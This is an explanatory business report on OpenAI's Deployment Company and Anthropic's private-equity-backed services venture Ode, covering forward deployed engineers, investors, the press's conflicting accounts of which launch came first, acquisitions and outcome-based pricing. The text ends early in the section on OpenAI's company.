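# OpenAI's Deployment Company and Anthropic's Enterprise Services Venture: Was One a Response to the Other?

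## What the two companies are and why AI developers set them up

On 4 May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, announced a new company that would send engineers into mid-sized businesses to build systems on Claude. Its founding partners were the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. On 11 May OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, which sends engineers into businesses to do the same with OpenAI's models. The timing and the companies' apparent similarity immediately raised the question of whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic.

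Each developer also had reasons of its own for wanting such a company, and they begin with what an AI developer ordinarily sells.

### What a subscription leaves undone

AI developers sell access to their models. People and companies subscribe to a chatbot or a coding tool, or a company pays to connect its own software to a model through an API. The developer runs the model on its own computers, and the customer works out how to use it.

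That suits a programmer, who can put a model to work the same afternoon, much better than it suits a network of doctors' practices. In Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), which uses this example, clinicians spend hours a day on documentation, coding treatments for billing, getting insurers' approval in advance and compliance reviews. A subscription gives them a capable chatbot, but somebody still has to connect it to the patient records, fit it into the software the staff already use and decide which forms a doctor must check. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* makes a similar point about private equity owners, who could buy their companies licences from OpenAI or Anthropic but would then have to work out what to do with them.

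In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*, Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, described "a big gap" between what AI can do and the value the market gets from it. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) had described the same problem in January 2026, more than three months before either venture launched. It defined a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. So OpenAI knew about the problem before Anthropic announced its venture.

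Surveys support the two developers, at least on the size of the gap. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) reports that, of 4,454 chief executives surveyed in late 2025, 56% had seen no significant financial benefit from AI and only 12% had seen both lower costs and higher revenue. The consulting firm surveyed 351 of them again in May and June 2026 for PwC's *CEO Survey Snapshot* (2026), and about a third reported some kind of gain, roughly the same share as before. At about the same time, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive at work, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, a share that had not changed in a year.

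These firms are not neutral, because McKinsey has invested in DeployCo, PwC is one of Anthropic's partners, and both make money by advising companies on problems of this kind. The answers are also managers' own estimates. Still, two competing firms asked different questions of different people and got similar numbers.

The reason for the gap is less clear. A business may fail to profit from AI because nobody installed it properly or because the technology does little for that business, and it is hard to tell which from a survey of managers. OpenAI favours the first explanation. Its *Enterprise signals* reports that the companies furthest ahead have the same models as everyone else but use them differently. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but a well-run company might use AI better and also profit more for reasons unrelated to AI.

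Marc Nachmann, who runs asset and wealth management at Goldman Sachs, also blamed the difficulty of installing AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and OpenAI establish joint ventures on Wall Street* (2026) reports that he told CNBC there is a "big shortage" of people who know how to fit AI into existing business processes, and that "having the model alone doesn't change your workflows or how you operate." Nachmann was promoting a company in which Goldman had just invested, but smaller businesses do seem to be falling behind. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 54% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of those at smaller ones. For AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task without supervision, the share rose from 27% to 40% in a year at the large organisations and stayed at about 22% at the smaller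 ones.

### The forward deployed engineer

The people Nachmann had in mind are called forward deployed engineers, or FDEs. They work inside a customer's organisation to build and install software for it. According to *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?*, the title was coined about two decades ago by Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and large companies. Lichtenberg (2026) compared Anthropic's venture to Palantir in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, and Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) made the same comparison for OpenAI's company.

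*The Palantirization of everything* (Andrusko, 2026) describes Palantir's method. Andrusko, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is sceptical of the companies that imitate it. A small team moves into the customer's organisation, often for months. It learns how the work is done, connects separate data systems, and builds tools for that customer on Palantir's existing platform. The first contract is usually small, perhaps a short training camp and a few licences, and Palantir will pay for some of its engineers' time to win an important customer. If the tools prove useful, the customer adds more, and over the years the revenue shifts from the engineers' labour towards software subscriptions.

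The AI developers describe a similar routine. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026), DeployCo's engineers first diagnose where AI would help most. They then pick a few workflows with the customer's managers, and design, build, test and install systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

Suppose a hospital group wants to fix its billing. A management consultant would study the problem and recommend changes for the hospital to carry out. A software company would sell it much the same product it sells to every other hospital, and leave the setup to the hospital's own technicians or to a systems integrator (a firm that connects software from several suppliers to a customer's existing systems). An outsourcing firm would take over the billing with its own staff. A forward deployed engineer would build a tool for the hospital's own billing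 staff and stay until it works. Everest Group's *Forward Deployed Software Engineers* describes Palantir's engineers as builders who remain in the client's environment until the system is running in production.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that both ventures look very much like consultancies, however their founders present them. Andrusko argues that Palantir differs from a consulting firm because it builds its custom work on a shared platform. Andrusko worries that a company that copies only the embedded engineers will end up with thousands of one-off systems it cannot maintain and the thin profits of a services business.

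Cost is the other difficulty. When Palantir went public in 2020, Quartz judged its embedded engineers "very expensive to scale". Palantir has since done well. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) gives its latest quarterly revenue as $1.94 billion, up 93% in a year. But Palantir built its business on counterterrorism and battlefield logistics, where customers would pay almost anything for a system that worked. Andrusko argues that a mid-sized company hoping to improve its sales process by 8% cannot justify months of engineers on site. That objection applies directly to Anthropic's venture, which aims at mid-sized companies. Lin's answer, as Axios reported it, is that the venture will develop "templates" to reuse from one customer to the next. Every customer's system also uses the same model, which does part of what Palantir's platform does. Only the companies'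 accounts can show whether this reduces custom work enough to make the business profitable.

The developers' stated reason for doing this work themselves, rather than leaving it to firms like Accenture or Deloitte, is that the systems need upkeep. In a joint press release with its partners, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude's abilities change every month or even every week, so the systems customers build on it have to change too, and engineers in close touch with the research teams can plan for that. OpenAI made nearly the same argument for DeployCo a week later. The argument is technically fair, but it is also a sales pitch, because a business that has rebuilt its billing around one developer's models will be reluctant to switch to another's.

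The developers also had plainer commercial reasons. Axios noted in its reporting on Northslope that as the leading models become comparable, it gets harder to win customers on model quality alone. Services are also a bigger market than software. Lichtenberg writes, without giving a source, that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. And both developers wanted more business customers before going public.

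Demand for such engineers was growing quickly before either launch. Andrusko wrote in January 2026 that job postings for them had risen by 800% to 1,000% in a year, depending on who counted, and that founders were pitching their startups as "Palantir, but for X". Fore cites figures from the labour-market data firm Lightcast showing that postings between January and August 2026 were up by more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, while technology postings overall grew by 13%. The median advertised salary passed $188,000, against about $145,000 for an ordinary software engineer. The percentages start from a small base and include the AI developers' own hiring, but the higher salaries suggest that these engineers are hard to find. Because the idea was already popular, either developer could have borrowed it from Palantir, or from any number of startups, without looking at the other.

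Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools, which suggests that demand for outside help may be limited. Commenting on the results, Van der Veken said company leaders were increasingly asking what they would need to build AI tools with their own staff. If the models get good enough at installing themselves, the shortage that Nachmann described may not last.

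### Why private equity firms are useful

The engineers need customers, and the investors can help provide them. A private equity firm buys whole companies or large stakes in them, tries to raise their value and later sells them. The companies it holds are called its portfolio companies. Private equity firms became known for changing how these companies operate, and PYMNTS's *Private Equity Firms Embrace AI to Streamline Operations* lists new management, better pricing, tighter supply chains and wider profit margins.

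A private equity firm can press dozens of its companies to adopt AI at once. Vista, which specialises in software, requires each of its more than 85 portfolio companies to submit goals for generative AI and quantify the expected benefits, according to Bain & Company's *Global Private Equity Report*. One agreement with such a firm can therefore give an AI developer access to dozens of companies it would otherwise have to approach separately. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and Anthropic refers to "hundreds of companies" in its investors' networks. One example is Chamberlain, a maker of garage-door openers owned by Blackstone. Engineers from Anthropic's venture, named Ode in July 2026, were working there by August, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

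The private equity firms were worried because many of them own software companies whose products AI threatens to replace, and many of their other companies have already lost time and money on failed AI experiments. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) described their motives as both "offensive and defensive": they might end up owning part of the next McKinsey, and they get expert help for the companies they own now and those they buy later.

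The double role creates a conflict of interest. When a portfolio company hires the AI services firm, its owner gains as a shareholder in the seller, even if another supplier would have been better. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *AI partnerships at PE firms could put millions of jobs at risk* (2026) objects that the deals give private equity-backed companies an incentive to adopt tools their owners have invested in, and that this could speed up job cuts. The incentive exists whether or not the job cuts follow. It also makes early sales a poor test of either venture, because a customer whose owner holds shares in the supplier has not chosen quite freely.

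How much an investor can gain depends on the kind of stake it holds. Common equity is ordinary ownership, which pays out last and has no promised return. Preferred equity pays out before common equity, often with a promised minimum return. The pre-money valuation is what investors agree a company is worth before their new money goes in, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Axios reported terms for DeployCo of $4 billion invested at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, which gives a post-money valuation of $14 billion.

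### An earlier case: Avanade

Microsoft set up a similar company in 2000. It formed Avanade with the consulting firm Accenture to install Windows and other Microsoft products at large companies, a precedent Axios noted while OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating with investors. Avanade was a joint venture, a company that several parties set up and fund for a shared purpose. Like OpenAI and Anthropic now, Microsoft had products that big customers struggled to put in place by themselves, and it shared the job with a partner. Accenture eventually bought a controlling stake, and Microsoft kept a minority stake.

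Axios called the comparison inexact, and the main difference is the partners. Accenture's business was installing technology, so it brought Avanade the skill that Microsoft needed. Private equity firms bring money and customers but few engineers, so both new companies set about buying engineering firms almost as soon as they were formed. Accenture now works alongside Anthropic's venture, as part of the network of consulting firms that installs Claude for Anthropic's largest customers.

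The two ventures also differ in control. OpenAI owns a majority of DeployCo and controls it. Anthropic started with a minority stake in its venture, equal to those of Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, which is roughly the position Microsoft eventually reached.

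## How the press connected the two launches

In May 2026 the press gave four accounts of how the two launches were connected. Some outlets reported only that OpenAI's came after Anthropic's. Others wrote that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's success with business customers, that the two developers were making the same move at the same time, or that OpenAI had acted first. The accounts conflict partly because the outlets counted different events as the start.

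### What came out when

The press had covered OpenAI's talks with investors since at least 16 March, when Bloomberg published *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026). On Sunday 3 May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was finalising a joint venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and other firms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic nears $1.5 billion AI joint venture with Wall Street firms* (2026). By 9:38 the next morning in New York, MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) had relayed a new Bloomberg report that OpenAI had secured more than $4 billion from 19 investors for its own venture. At 10:37, Lichtenberg covered Anthropic's official announcement for Fortune.

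News of OpenAI's fundraising therefore probably came out shortly before Anthropic's announcement. The order is uncertain because Anthropic's post has a date but no time, and Lichtenberg may have taken a while to write the article.

OpenAI announced nothing that day. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* noted that Bloomberg's story came from one anonymous source. On 5 May, Axios wrote that both developers had completed their deals but that OpenAI would announce its deal later in the month. OpenAI's announcement on 11 May confirmed the source's account of the amount, the number of investors and OpenAI's majority control.

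Which company came first depended on what a reporter counted. Anthropic was a week ahead by official announcements, the two were about a day apart by the May stories about money, and OpenAI was arguably ahead by the spring reports about its plans.

### One launch after the other

Most coverage that put OpenAI second was careful. CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own* described OpenAI's company as "following on the heels of a similar announcement" by Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch AI Deployment Arms to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Chandler, 2026), on the technology site TechRepublic, said OpenAI's announcement came "a week after" Anthropic's. Both statements are true of the official announcements.

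CRN did not say that Anthropic's launch prompted OpenAI's, though a reader could take "on the heels" to mean that. Most of its article describes who is backing DeployCo and how it will work with customers. Chandler called OpenAI's motive "quite clear" and said the company wanted to move customers from experimenting with AI to making automation central to their operations. Chandler also thought both developers were looking for a way to turn a profit on their models. OpenAI would have had both reasons even if Anthropic had never announced anything.

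TechInformed, which correctly dated Anthropic's announcement to 4 May, wrote that OpenAI's model "mirrors a similar move by Anthropic". That could mean that OpenAI copied Anthropic or only that the two ventures are similar.

### An answer to Anthropic's success

Other outlets did suggest that OpenAI's launch was a response to Anthropic's growing business with companies, which is separate from its new venture. OpenAI could have spent months preparing a response to that growth, but it would have had only a week to prepare one to the announcement of 4 May.

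Reuters reporters Kachwala and Vinn drew the mildest connection in *OpenAI creates new unit with $4 billion investment*, published on 11 May. They wrote that OpenAI's venture "comes as rival Anthropic enjoys strong success" in selling to businesses. "Comes as" is a common news phrase that links two facts without claiming that one caused the other. Further down, they described the two joint ventures as ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had "separately created". Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026), also from 11 May, called Anthropic's venture "a comparable effort" and did not suggest that either company was responding to the other.

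The most direct wording came from The Next Web, a technology news site. In *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* (2026), it described DeployCo as "part joint venture, part consulting acquisition, part response to Anthropic." In context, "response" seems to mean a response to Anthropic's success with business customers rather than to its launch of 4 May. The Next Web explained that business contracts had "skewed toward Anthropic over the past twelve months", and called DeployCo OpenAI's most concrete attempt yet to close the gap. It came a little closer to linking the two launches when it wrote that Anthropic had been investing in help for its customers, through partner firms and acquisitions, and that OpenAI was "now matching that with a different structure." It mentioned Anthropic's joint venture only later, as an example of the developers' different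 approaches.

As a second explanation, The Next Web wrote that investors had begun to doubt OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and that DeployCo was "in part a response to that scrutiny", because it gave them contracts and bookings to measure. The article cites no source inside OpenAI for either motive, so both are best read as the writer's interpretation.

*OpenAI Launches Enterprise Deployment Unit as AI Vendor Race Shifts Toward Services* (Willing, 2026), an article on the trade site CX Today, describes OpenAI as pushing into services "as competition heats up with rivals like Anthropic". It covers Anthropic's growth in business customers and its new products for banks and law firms, but does not mention the company's services venture.

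Less careful outlets used stronger language. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026), a reprint from another site, called DeployCo part of a "structural counter-offensive". The article linked the launch to an index from Ramp, which tracks what businesses pay for. The index had just put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI disputed the figures and, according to Latin Post, then "followed its rebuttal with action" by launching DeployCo on 11 May. The article gives no date for the rebuttal. Even if the rebuttal did come before the launch, that would prove little, because according to the article Ramp published the index that same week, and by then OpenAI's investors had already agreed to put in their money.

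Better-informed reporters had linked OpenAI's venture to Anthropic's sales before either launch. On 22 April the Financial Times' *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture* described the venture as "part of its effort to beat rival Anthropic" in selling AI tools to businesses. It reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than trebled since the start of the year thanks to products such as its coding tool, Claude Code. It also reported that Anthropic was negotiating a similar venture with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, but did not suggest that this was why OpenAI wanted one.

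The Financial Times had spoken to people who knew OpenAI's plans, so its account carries more weight than anything The Next Web or Latin Post wrote in May. But the reporters did not attribute the line about beating Anthropic to those people, and OpenAI declined to comment. The article also appeared 12 days before Anthropic announced its venture, so it cannot have been describing a reaction to that announcement.

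### The same move at the same time

Anthropic's announcement and Bloomberg's story about OpenAI came out on the same morning, 4 May, and most outlets covered the two together. Axios wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had "both been working to launch joint ventures" with Wall Street firms. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up enterprise push* (2026) described the rivals as "racing to win over more enterprise customers", and Lichtenberg wrote that OpenAI was reportedly pursuing "a near-identical structure" to Anthropic's.

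Some of these articles suggested why both developers might have acted at once. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Secure Billions From Wall Street Partnerships* cited their plans to sell shares to the public, probably within the year. The Daily Upside's *Anthropic, OpenAI Team with Private Equity to Rev Up AI Adoption* also linked the "dual push" to the planned share sales, but added that OpenAI was under greater pressure. The Wall Street Journal had reported the week before that OpenAI had missed important revenue and user targets and was steadily losing ground to Anthropic. The Daily Upside therefore gave grounds for two compatible explanations, a shared deadline and an effort by OpenAI to catch up with Anthropic.

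ITdaily's *Anthropic and OpenAI hope to sell AI faster through new ventures* made the boldest claim of this kind, that the two developers were acting "simultaneously, but independently". The dates support "simultaneously", but independence is much harder to establish from outside. By late April the Financial Times had reported that both developers were negotiating with private equity firms, so each probably knew about the other's talks.

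Holger Mueller, the Constellation Research analyst who thought both ventures looked like consultancies, told SiliconANGLE on 4 May that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be in "parade-style lockstep with the way they keep mirroring each other's actions." Of the remarks made that week, this comes closest to a claim of imitation, but Mueller described the imitation as mutual and did not say which company led. It was also an outsider's same-day impression of a pattern that Mueller thought went beyond these two ventures.

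Mueller's other comments suggest how the two developers could have launched similar ventures at about the same time without copying each other. Mueller said AI was becoming more like ordinary business software, which customers need consultants to help them with. Mueller also saw the billions that both developers had raised, despite having no consulting experience, as a sign of how desperate investors were to get into AI. If investors were that eager, each developer could have raised the money that spring whether or not the other was trying to.

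### OpenAI first

The Next Web also published the opposite story. Its article on the Wall Street Journal's report, *Anthropic and Wall Street are building a $1.5bn pipeline into private equity*, went up just before Anthropic's announcement, which The Next Web expected on the Monday. The article said that "OpenAI's DeployCo arrived first" and that Anthropic's structure would look familiar as a result. A day or so later, The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) described the two deals as "in many ways, mirror images". By 11 May, about eight days after the first article, the site was calling DeployCo "part response to Anthropic".

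The three articles contradict one another less than they seem to. The first was based on April press reports about OpenAI's terms, the second on a comparison of two deals that became public on the same day, and the third on Anthropic's sales over the previous year. But the claim that OpenAI "arrived first" is weak. In the same article, The Next Web said it had also reported the outline of Anthropic's venture in April, when the planned sum was nearer $1 billion. Both plans had therefore been public for weeks before either company launched.

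### Mistakes in the coverage

The Next Web put OpenAI first by writing that it had "announced" DeployCo in April. OpenAI had made no announcement. The details came from the Financial Times' unnamed sources, and OpenAI and five of its investors declined to comment. The site's next article said OpenAI had "confirmed" the deal on 4 May, but that news still came from an anonymous source cited by Bloomberg. SiliconANGLE made a similar error that day when it wrote that both developers were announcing new companies. These errors make the two official announcements, which came a week apart, look simultaneous or reverse their order.

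Moving Anthropic's announcement from 4 May, the date on its own post, to 11 May has the same effect. Readers could easily get the wrong date from Chandler's article, which appeared on 18 May and twice placed Anthropic's news "last week", which would be the week of OpenAI's launch. Chandler probably wrote it a few days before it went online. The opening correctly puts OpenAI's announcement a week after Anthropic's.

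Another confusion made OpenAI's company look larger than it was. SiliconANGLE mistook the $10 billion pre-money valuation for the investment, which was about $4 billion, and wrote that OpenAI and its partners planned to "inject as much as $10 billion". Eight days later Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Launches The Deployment Company*, wrote that the total investment could reach $10 billion. Miller seems to have relied on the earlier coverage, because the article also used the company's name from before the launch and listed Dragoneer, an investment firm that appeared in the 4 May reports but not in the lists that Axios, CRN and Chandler gave after OpenAI announced the company. OpenAI had a little under three times as much to spend as Anthropic, which had $1.5 billion, but the $10 billion figure made it look like nearly seven times as much.

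The Next Web wrongly introduced Anthropic's venture with the words "this one is bigger", but a few paragraphs later correctly described its funding as "smaller in absolute dollars". Latin Post called Ara Kharazian, the economist behind Ramp's index, "Anthropic's Own Economist" in a heading, although it correctly described Kharazian as working for Ramp in the article itself. The heading makes an outside analyst's warning that Anthropic might lose its lead read like an admission by Anthropic. ITdaily was nearly right that the developers had "different partners", but Goldman Sachs invested in both.

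## Anthropic's services company, now called Ode

Anthropic and its partners announced their company on 4 May 2026 without naming it or saying who would run it. In their joint press release, which Blackstone (2026) also published, they called it a "standalone entity" and said that Anthropic staff would work inside its team. The venture was therefore separate from Anthropic but relied on it for some of its engineers and for the models they would install.

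### Who owns it

In May, the partners named four founders: Anthropic; Blackstone, which manages more than $1.3 trillion in assets; Hellman & Friedman, a private equity firm that makes a few large investments; and Goldman Sachs. The other backers they listed were the investment firms General Atlantic, Leonard Green and Apollo Global Management, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Marc Nachmann of Goldman called the venture a "compelling investment opportunity for our clients", so at least part of Goldman's stake probably belongs to its clients.

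By July, Goldman was listed less prominently among the company's backers. The press release that introduced the company's present name listed only Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman as founding partners and put Goldman among the other investors (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). The partners did not explain the change, but it is consistent with the reported investments. Parekh, summarising the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the three lead partners had each committed about $300 million of the $1.5 billion total. If every investor paid the same price per share, each of the three owns about a fifth of the company, and no two of them together could outvote all the other investors.

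That is only an estimate. The partners did not state their ownership shares or describe the board or voting rights in either press release. The investors may also have given Anthropic extra shares in return for its engineers and name.

Whatever its exact stake, Anthropic probably has more influence than a fifth of the shares would suggest. The other investors could outvote it, but they could not easily run the business without it, because Anthropic makes the models and lends the engineers, and its name is part of the company's name.

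On 26 October, Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Goldman first among the banks handling the sale, so Goldman had an interest in both companies' success. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Millward (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Caps A Breakout Year For Its Claude Partner Network*, pointed out that outsiders would now see its finances every quarter. They may still learn little about Ode, because under American accounting rules a company with a large minority stake in another firm usually reports its share of that firm's profit or loss and leaves the firm's sales and costs out of its own.

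### How an engagement works

In Anthropic's example of an engagement with a hypothetical network of doctors' practices, a small team would first meet with clinicians and IT staff to learn how they spend the working day. Anthropic wrote that clinicians know where time is lost in a shift and what good care requires, so the engineers would build around that knowledge.

The venture's engineers and Anthropic's own applied AI staff would then build tools to fit the practices' existing routines. Anthropic did not describe a particular tool, but one could help practices get insurers' approval in advance. It might find the relevant notes in a patient's record, draft the request and hold it until a clinician has checked it. To build even this modest tool, the engineers would need access to the records, a rule about who may approve a draft, and old requests to test it on.

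After that, the engineers would support the tools long term, checking that the drafts are still correct whenever an insurer changes its forms or Anthropic releases a new model.

Anthropic reported no results here. It did not name a real group of practices or give a price, timetable or number of hours saved. Its stated aim was to let clinicians spend more time on patient care, which is a good aim but has turned out to be difficult to charge for.

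In May the partners had spoken only of installing Claude. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the approach was "Claude-first", meaning that engineers would use Anthropic's models where they could and rivals' models where they could not. Customers should welcome the choice, but Ode's engineers decide when Claude is good enough, and Anthropic, which owns part of Ode, earns money when they choose it.

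According to the business news site MarketScale, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic's internal applied AI team would keep handling "strategic and mission-aligned" deployments. That left commercial customers to the new company. The boundary is vague, since a large commercial customer could easily be strategic too.

### Fractional AI changes sides

The venture needed its own engineers, so it bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that builds AI systems for businesses. On 21 May, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reported that the venture had chosen the firm as its operational centre. People familiar with the terms said Fractional would end an 11-month partnership with OpenAI as part of the deal.

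Fractional had therefore been working with OpenAI since about the middle of 2025, and its departure was announced ten days after OpenAI launched DeployCo. The departure alone doesn't show much, because a company part-owned by Anthropic was unlikely to leave its core team in partnership with Anthropic's main rival, and nobody has published how much business Fractional did for OpenAI. The deal does show that these engineers can move quickly from working with OpenAI to working with Anthropic. Most of what they know, such as how to connect a model to a company's records and test whether it works, is useful with anyone's model. Any customer with a Fractional system built on OpenAI's models would still need someone to maintain it, which may be one reason the company did not limit itself to Claude.

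Fractional also supplied the management. On 15 July the partners introduced the company as "Ode with Anthropic", with Fractional's co-founders Chris Taylor as chief executive and Eddie Siegel as chief technology officer. They had held the same jobs at Fractional, where they had worked together on the kind of project Ode would take on. Hellman & Friedman described Fractional's team, together with engineers from Anthropic, as Ode's "operational core".

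Ode's staff are also unusually senior. Most hold advanced degrees and have at least a decade of hands-on experience, according to Hellman & Friedman. More than half of the roughly 100 engineers had founded startups, according to *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (Dina, 2026), and a Blackstone executive compared them to special forces rather than an army. Taylor, however, told TechCrunch it was "pretty easy to imagine" Ode becoming a trillion-dollar company someday if it executed well.

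Ode can work with only a limited number of companies at once. Parekh put its engineering team at roughly 160 people in late August and described engineers working in pods of three at Chamberlain, the garage-door company. If Ode organised everyone that way, it would have about 53 pods, while its investors' networks contain hundreds of companies. Some of those companies would need several pods, and others might need one for a year.

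That month, Dina reported that Ode had roughly 100 engineers, while The State of AI, a news site that shares its name with McKinsey's report, said only that it employed more than 100 people, which is consistent with 160. Ode may have hired quickly over the summer, or the Wall Street Journal may have counted people whom Dina left out, perhaps the Anthropic engineers working alongside Ode's staff.

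### Casper Studios and the cheaper kind of work

Ode bought a second consultancy, Casper Studios, on 20 August. Hornstein, in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, called it the venture's first acquisition since its July launch; the purchase of Fractional came earlier, in May. Casper had about a dozen technical consultants and clients including Netflix, Pepsi and several hedge funds, according to The State of AI, which relayed Hornstein's reporting. Ode did not disclose the price.

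Unlike Fractional, Casper was already allied with Anthropic before Ode bought it. *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) reports that Casper had become a recognised Anthropic services partner in June. Casper had also worked with Ode on several projects. The purchase gave Ode more engineers, but it mostly moved people from one part of Anthropic's sales effort to another.

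Ode builds custom systems for a customer's hardest problems, while Casper sets up Anthropic's existing products so that many employees can use them. Casper writes "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular tasks, and builds "connectors", which link Claude to the customer's other software. At the medical practices, Ode's engineers might build the tool for insurers' approvals, and Casper's might connect Claude to the office calendar and write a skill for drafting letters the way the group likes them.

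This second kind of work matters a lot to Ode's finances. Taylor told The Information that much of what businesses need can be done with "the tooling that Anthropic is building on top of their models." According to The State of AI, a traditional consultancy puts large numbers of junior staff on routine work and bills for their hours. If Anthropic's products can do that work, a small senior team could compete with a much larger firm and keep more of its revenue. Using those products would also partly address Andrusko's worry about one-off systems.

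Nobody outside Ode can yet tell whether Taylor is right. The State of AI calls this the central open question about the company and notes that Ode is hedging by acquiring more engineers.

### Paying for results

By November, Ode was trying to switch to charging customers for the results its systems achieve, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. The article also reported that private equity firms and AI developers were still working out how to price this work and hire enough people to do it.

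Consultancies have traditionally charged for time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the medical group hires three engineers for 20 weeks at $10,000 a week each. It pays $600,000 even if nobody uses the tool. Under payment by results, the group might instead pay Ode a quarter of what the tool saves in its first year. Ode would earn $1 million if the tool saved $4 million, but only $100,000 if it saved $400,000, in which case Ode would probably lose money on the job.

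This arrangement shifts risk from the customer to Ode. Ode must also pay its engineers for months before any money comes in, which is easier for a company with wealthy investors than for a small consultancy.

AI gives Ode another reason to prefer charging for results. If Claude writes most of the code and a job takes five weeks instead of 20, a firm that bills by the week loses three quarters of its fee, while one that charges for what the work saves the client still earns the full fee. Fortune (2026) reported that Julien Bek, a partner at Sequoia, which backs Ode, had argued in April that the world's next great company would sell outcomes rather than software.

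The arrangement may not suit the mid-sized companies that Ode set out to serve, though. A billing tool might take about as long to build for a group with 50 doctors as for one with 500, but the larger group has far more to save. If Ode relied on a share of savings for its income, it would have good reason to look for bigger customers.

Then the two sides have to agree on what the result was. If the medical group's paperwork falls by a third in the year after the tool arrives, that may be partly because an insurer simplified its forms or the group hired two more clerks. The group could isolate the tool's effect by introducing it at half its sites and comparing them with the rest, but the other sites would have to wait for something that might be saving money.

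Saving time may not produce any cash. If every doctor gets back an hour a day and spends it with patients, Anthropic's stated aim will have been met, but the group's accounts may not change. The group would earn more only if doctors saw more patients, and would save money only if it employed fewer people. If a customer paid Ode for hours saved, it would be spending money it had not gained, while paying only for cash gains would give Ode a reason to push for job cuts or fuller appointment books.

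Some measures are also easy to game. If Ode took a share of any increase in billing, it would gain from a tool that chose the most expensive plausible code for each treatment. The group's revenue would rise at first, but insurers might later audit its bills.

The investors' double role adds a difficulty. If Ode and a Blackstone company disagreed over how much money a tool had saved, Blackstone might settle it quickly, but the other shareholders in each company would have reason to ask whether the figure was fair.

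### What customers have got so far

Ode had few results to show when it launched. MarketScale wrote that the next thing to watch for was its first published case studies. Some numbers have appeared since, and they illustrate the measurement problem.

The most specific reported result comes from Sphera, a software company that both Ode and Casper worked for before the acquisition. Ode built a custom internal tool, and Casper automated processes in customer support, consulting and project planning. Millward quotes a statement from Ode that the work reduced "bottlenecks" from time-intensive tasks by 70 percent. That could mean 70 percent fewer hours, shorter waits or fewer delayed jobs, which would be worth very different amounts to Sphera. The figure would also be a poor basis for billing because it comes from the seller and isn't tied to a sum of money.

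The numbers from Chamberlain are much bigger, but the largest is a forecast. Ode's engineers are helping Chamberlain build a "digital doorman", a service that uses home cameras to recognise familiar faces and announce packages. Parekh writes that Chamberlain now expects $500 million a year from this business by 2030, up from a projection of no more than $160 million before the venture. If Chamberlain earns the extra $340 million, Ode could claim some credit, but so could the people who make and sell the cameras, three million of which are being installed on homes this year. Chamberlain has already had one smaller success, an advertising campaign for Amazon's Prime Day sale that cost a tenth as much with AI tools, though Parekh does not say whether Ode built them.

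At the accounting firms Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, the work was at an earlier stage in August. Ode's engineers were mapping how auditors work so that AI agents could later take over some of the steps. This is the real counterpart of sitting down with the clinicians. Neither firm had yet reported any gains.

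## OpenAI's Deployment Company

OpenAI's majority stake gives it much tighter control of DeployCo than Anthropic has of Ode. At the launch, OpenAI said it had 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators as partners, though it named only 15. The private equity firm TPG leads the partners, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The founding partners include Goldman Sachs, which had backed Anthropic's venture a week earlier, and BBVA, a Spanish bank that was already an OpenAI customer.

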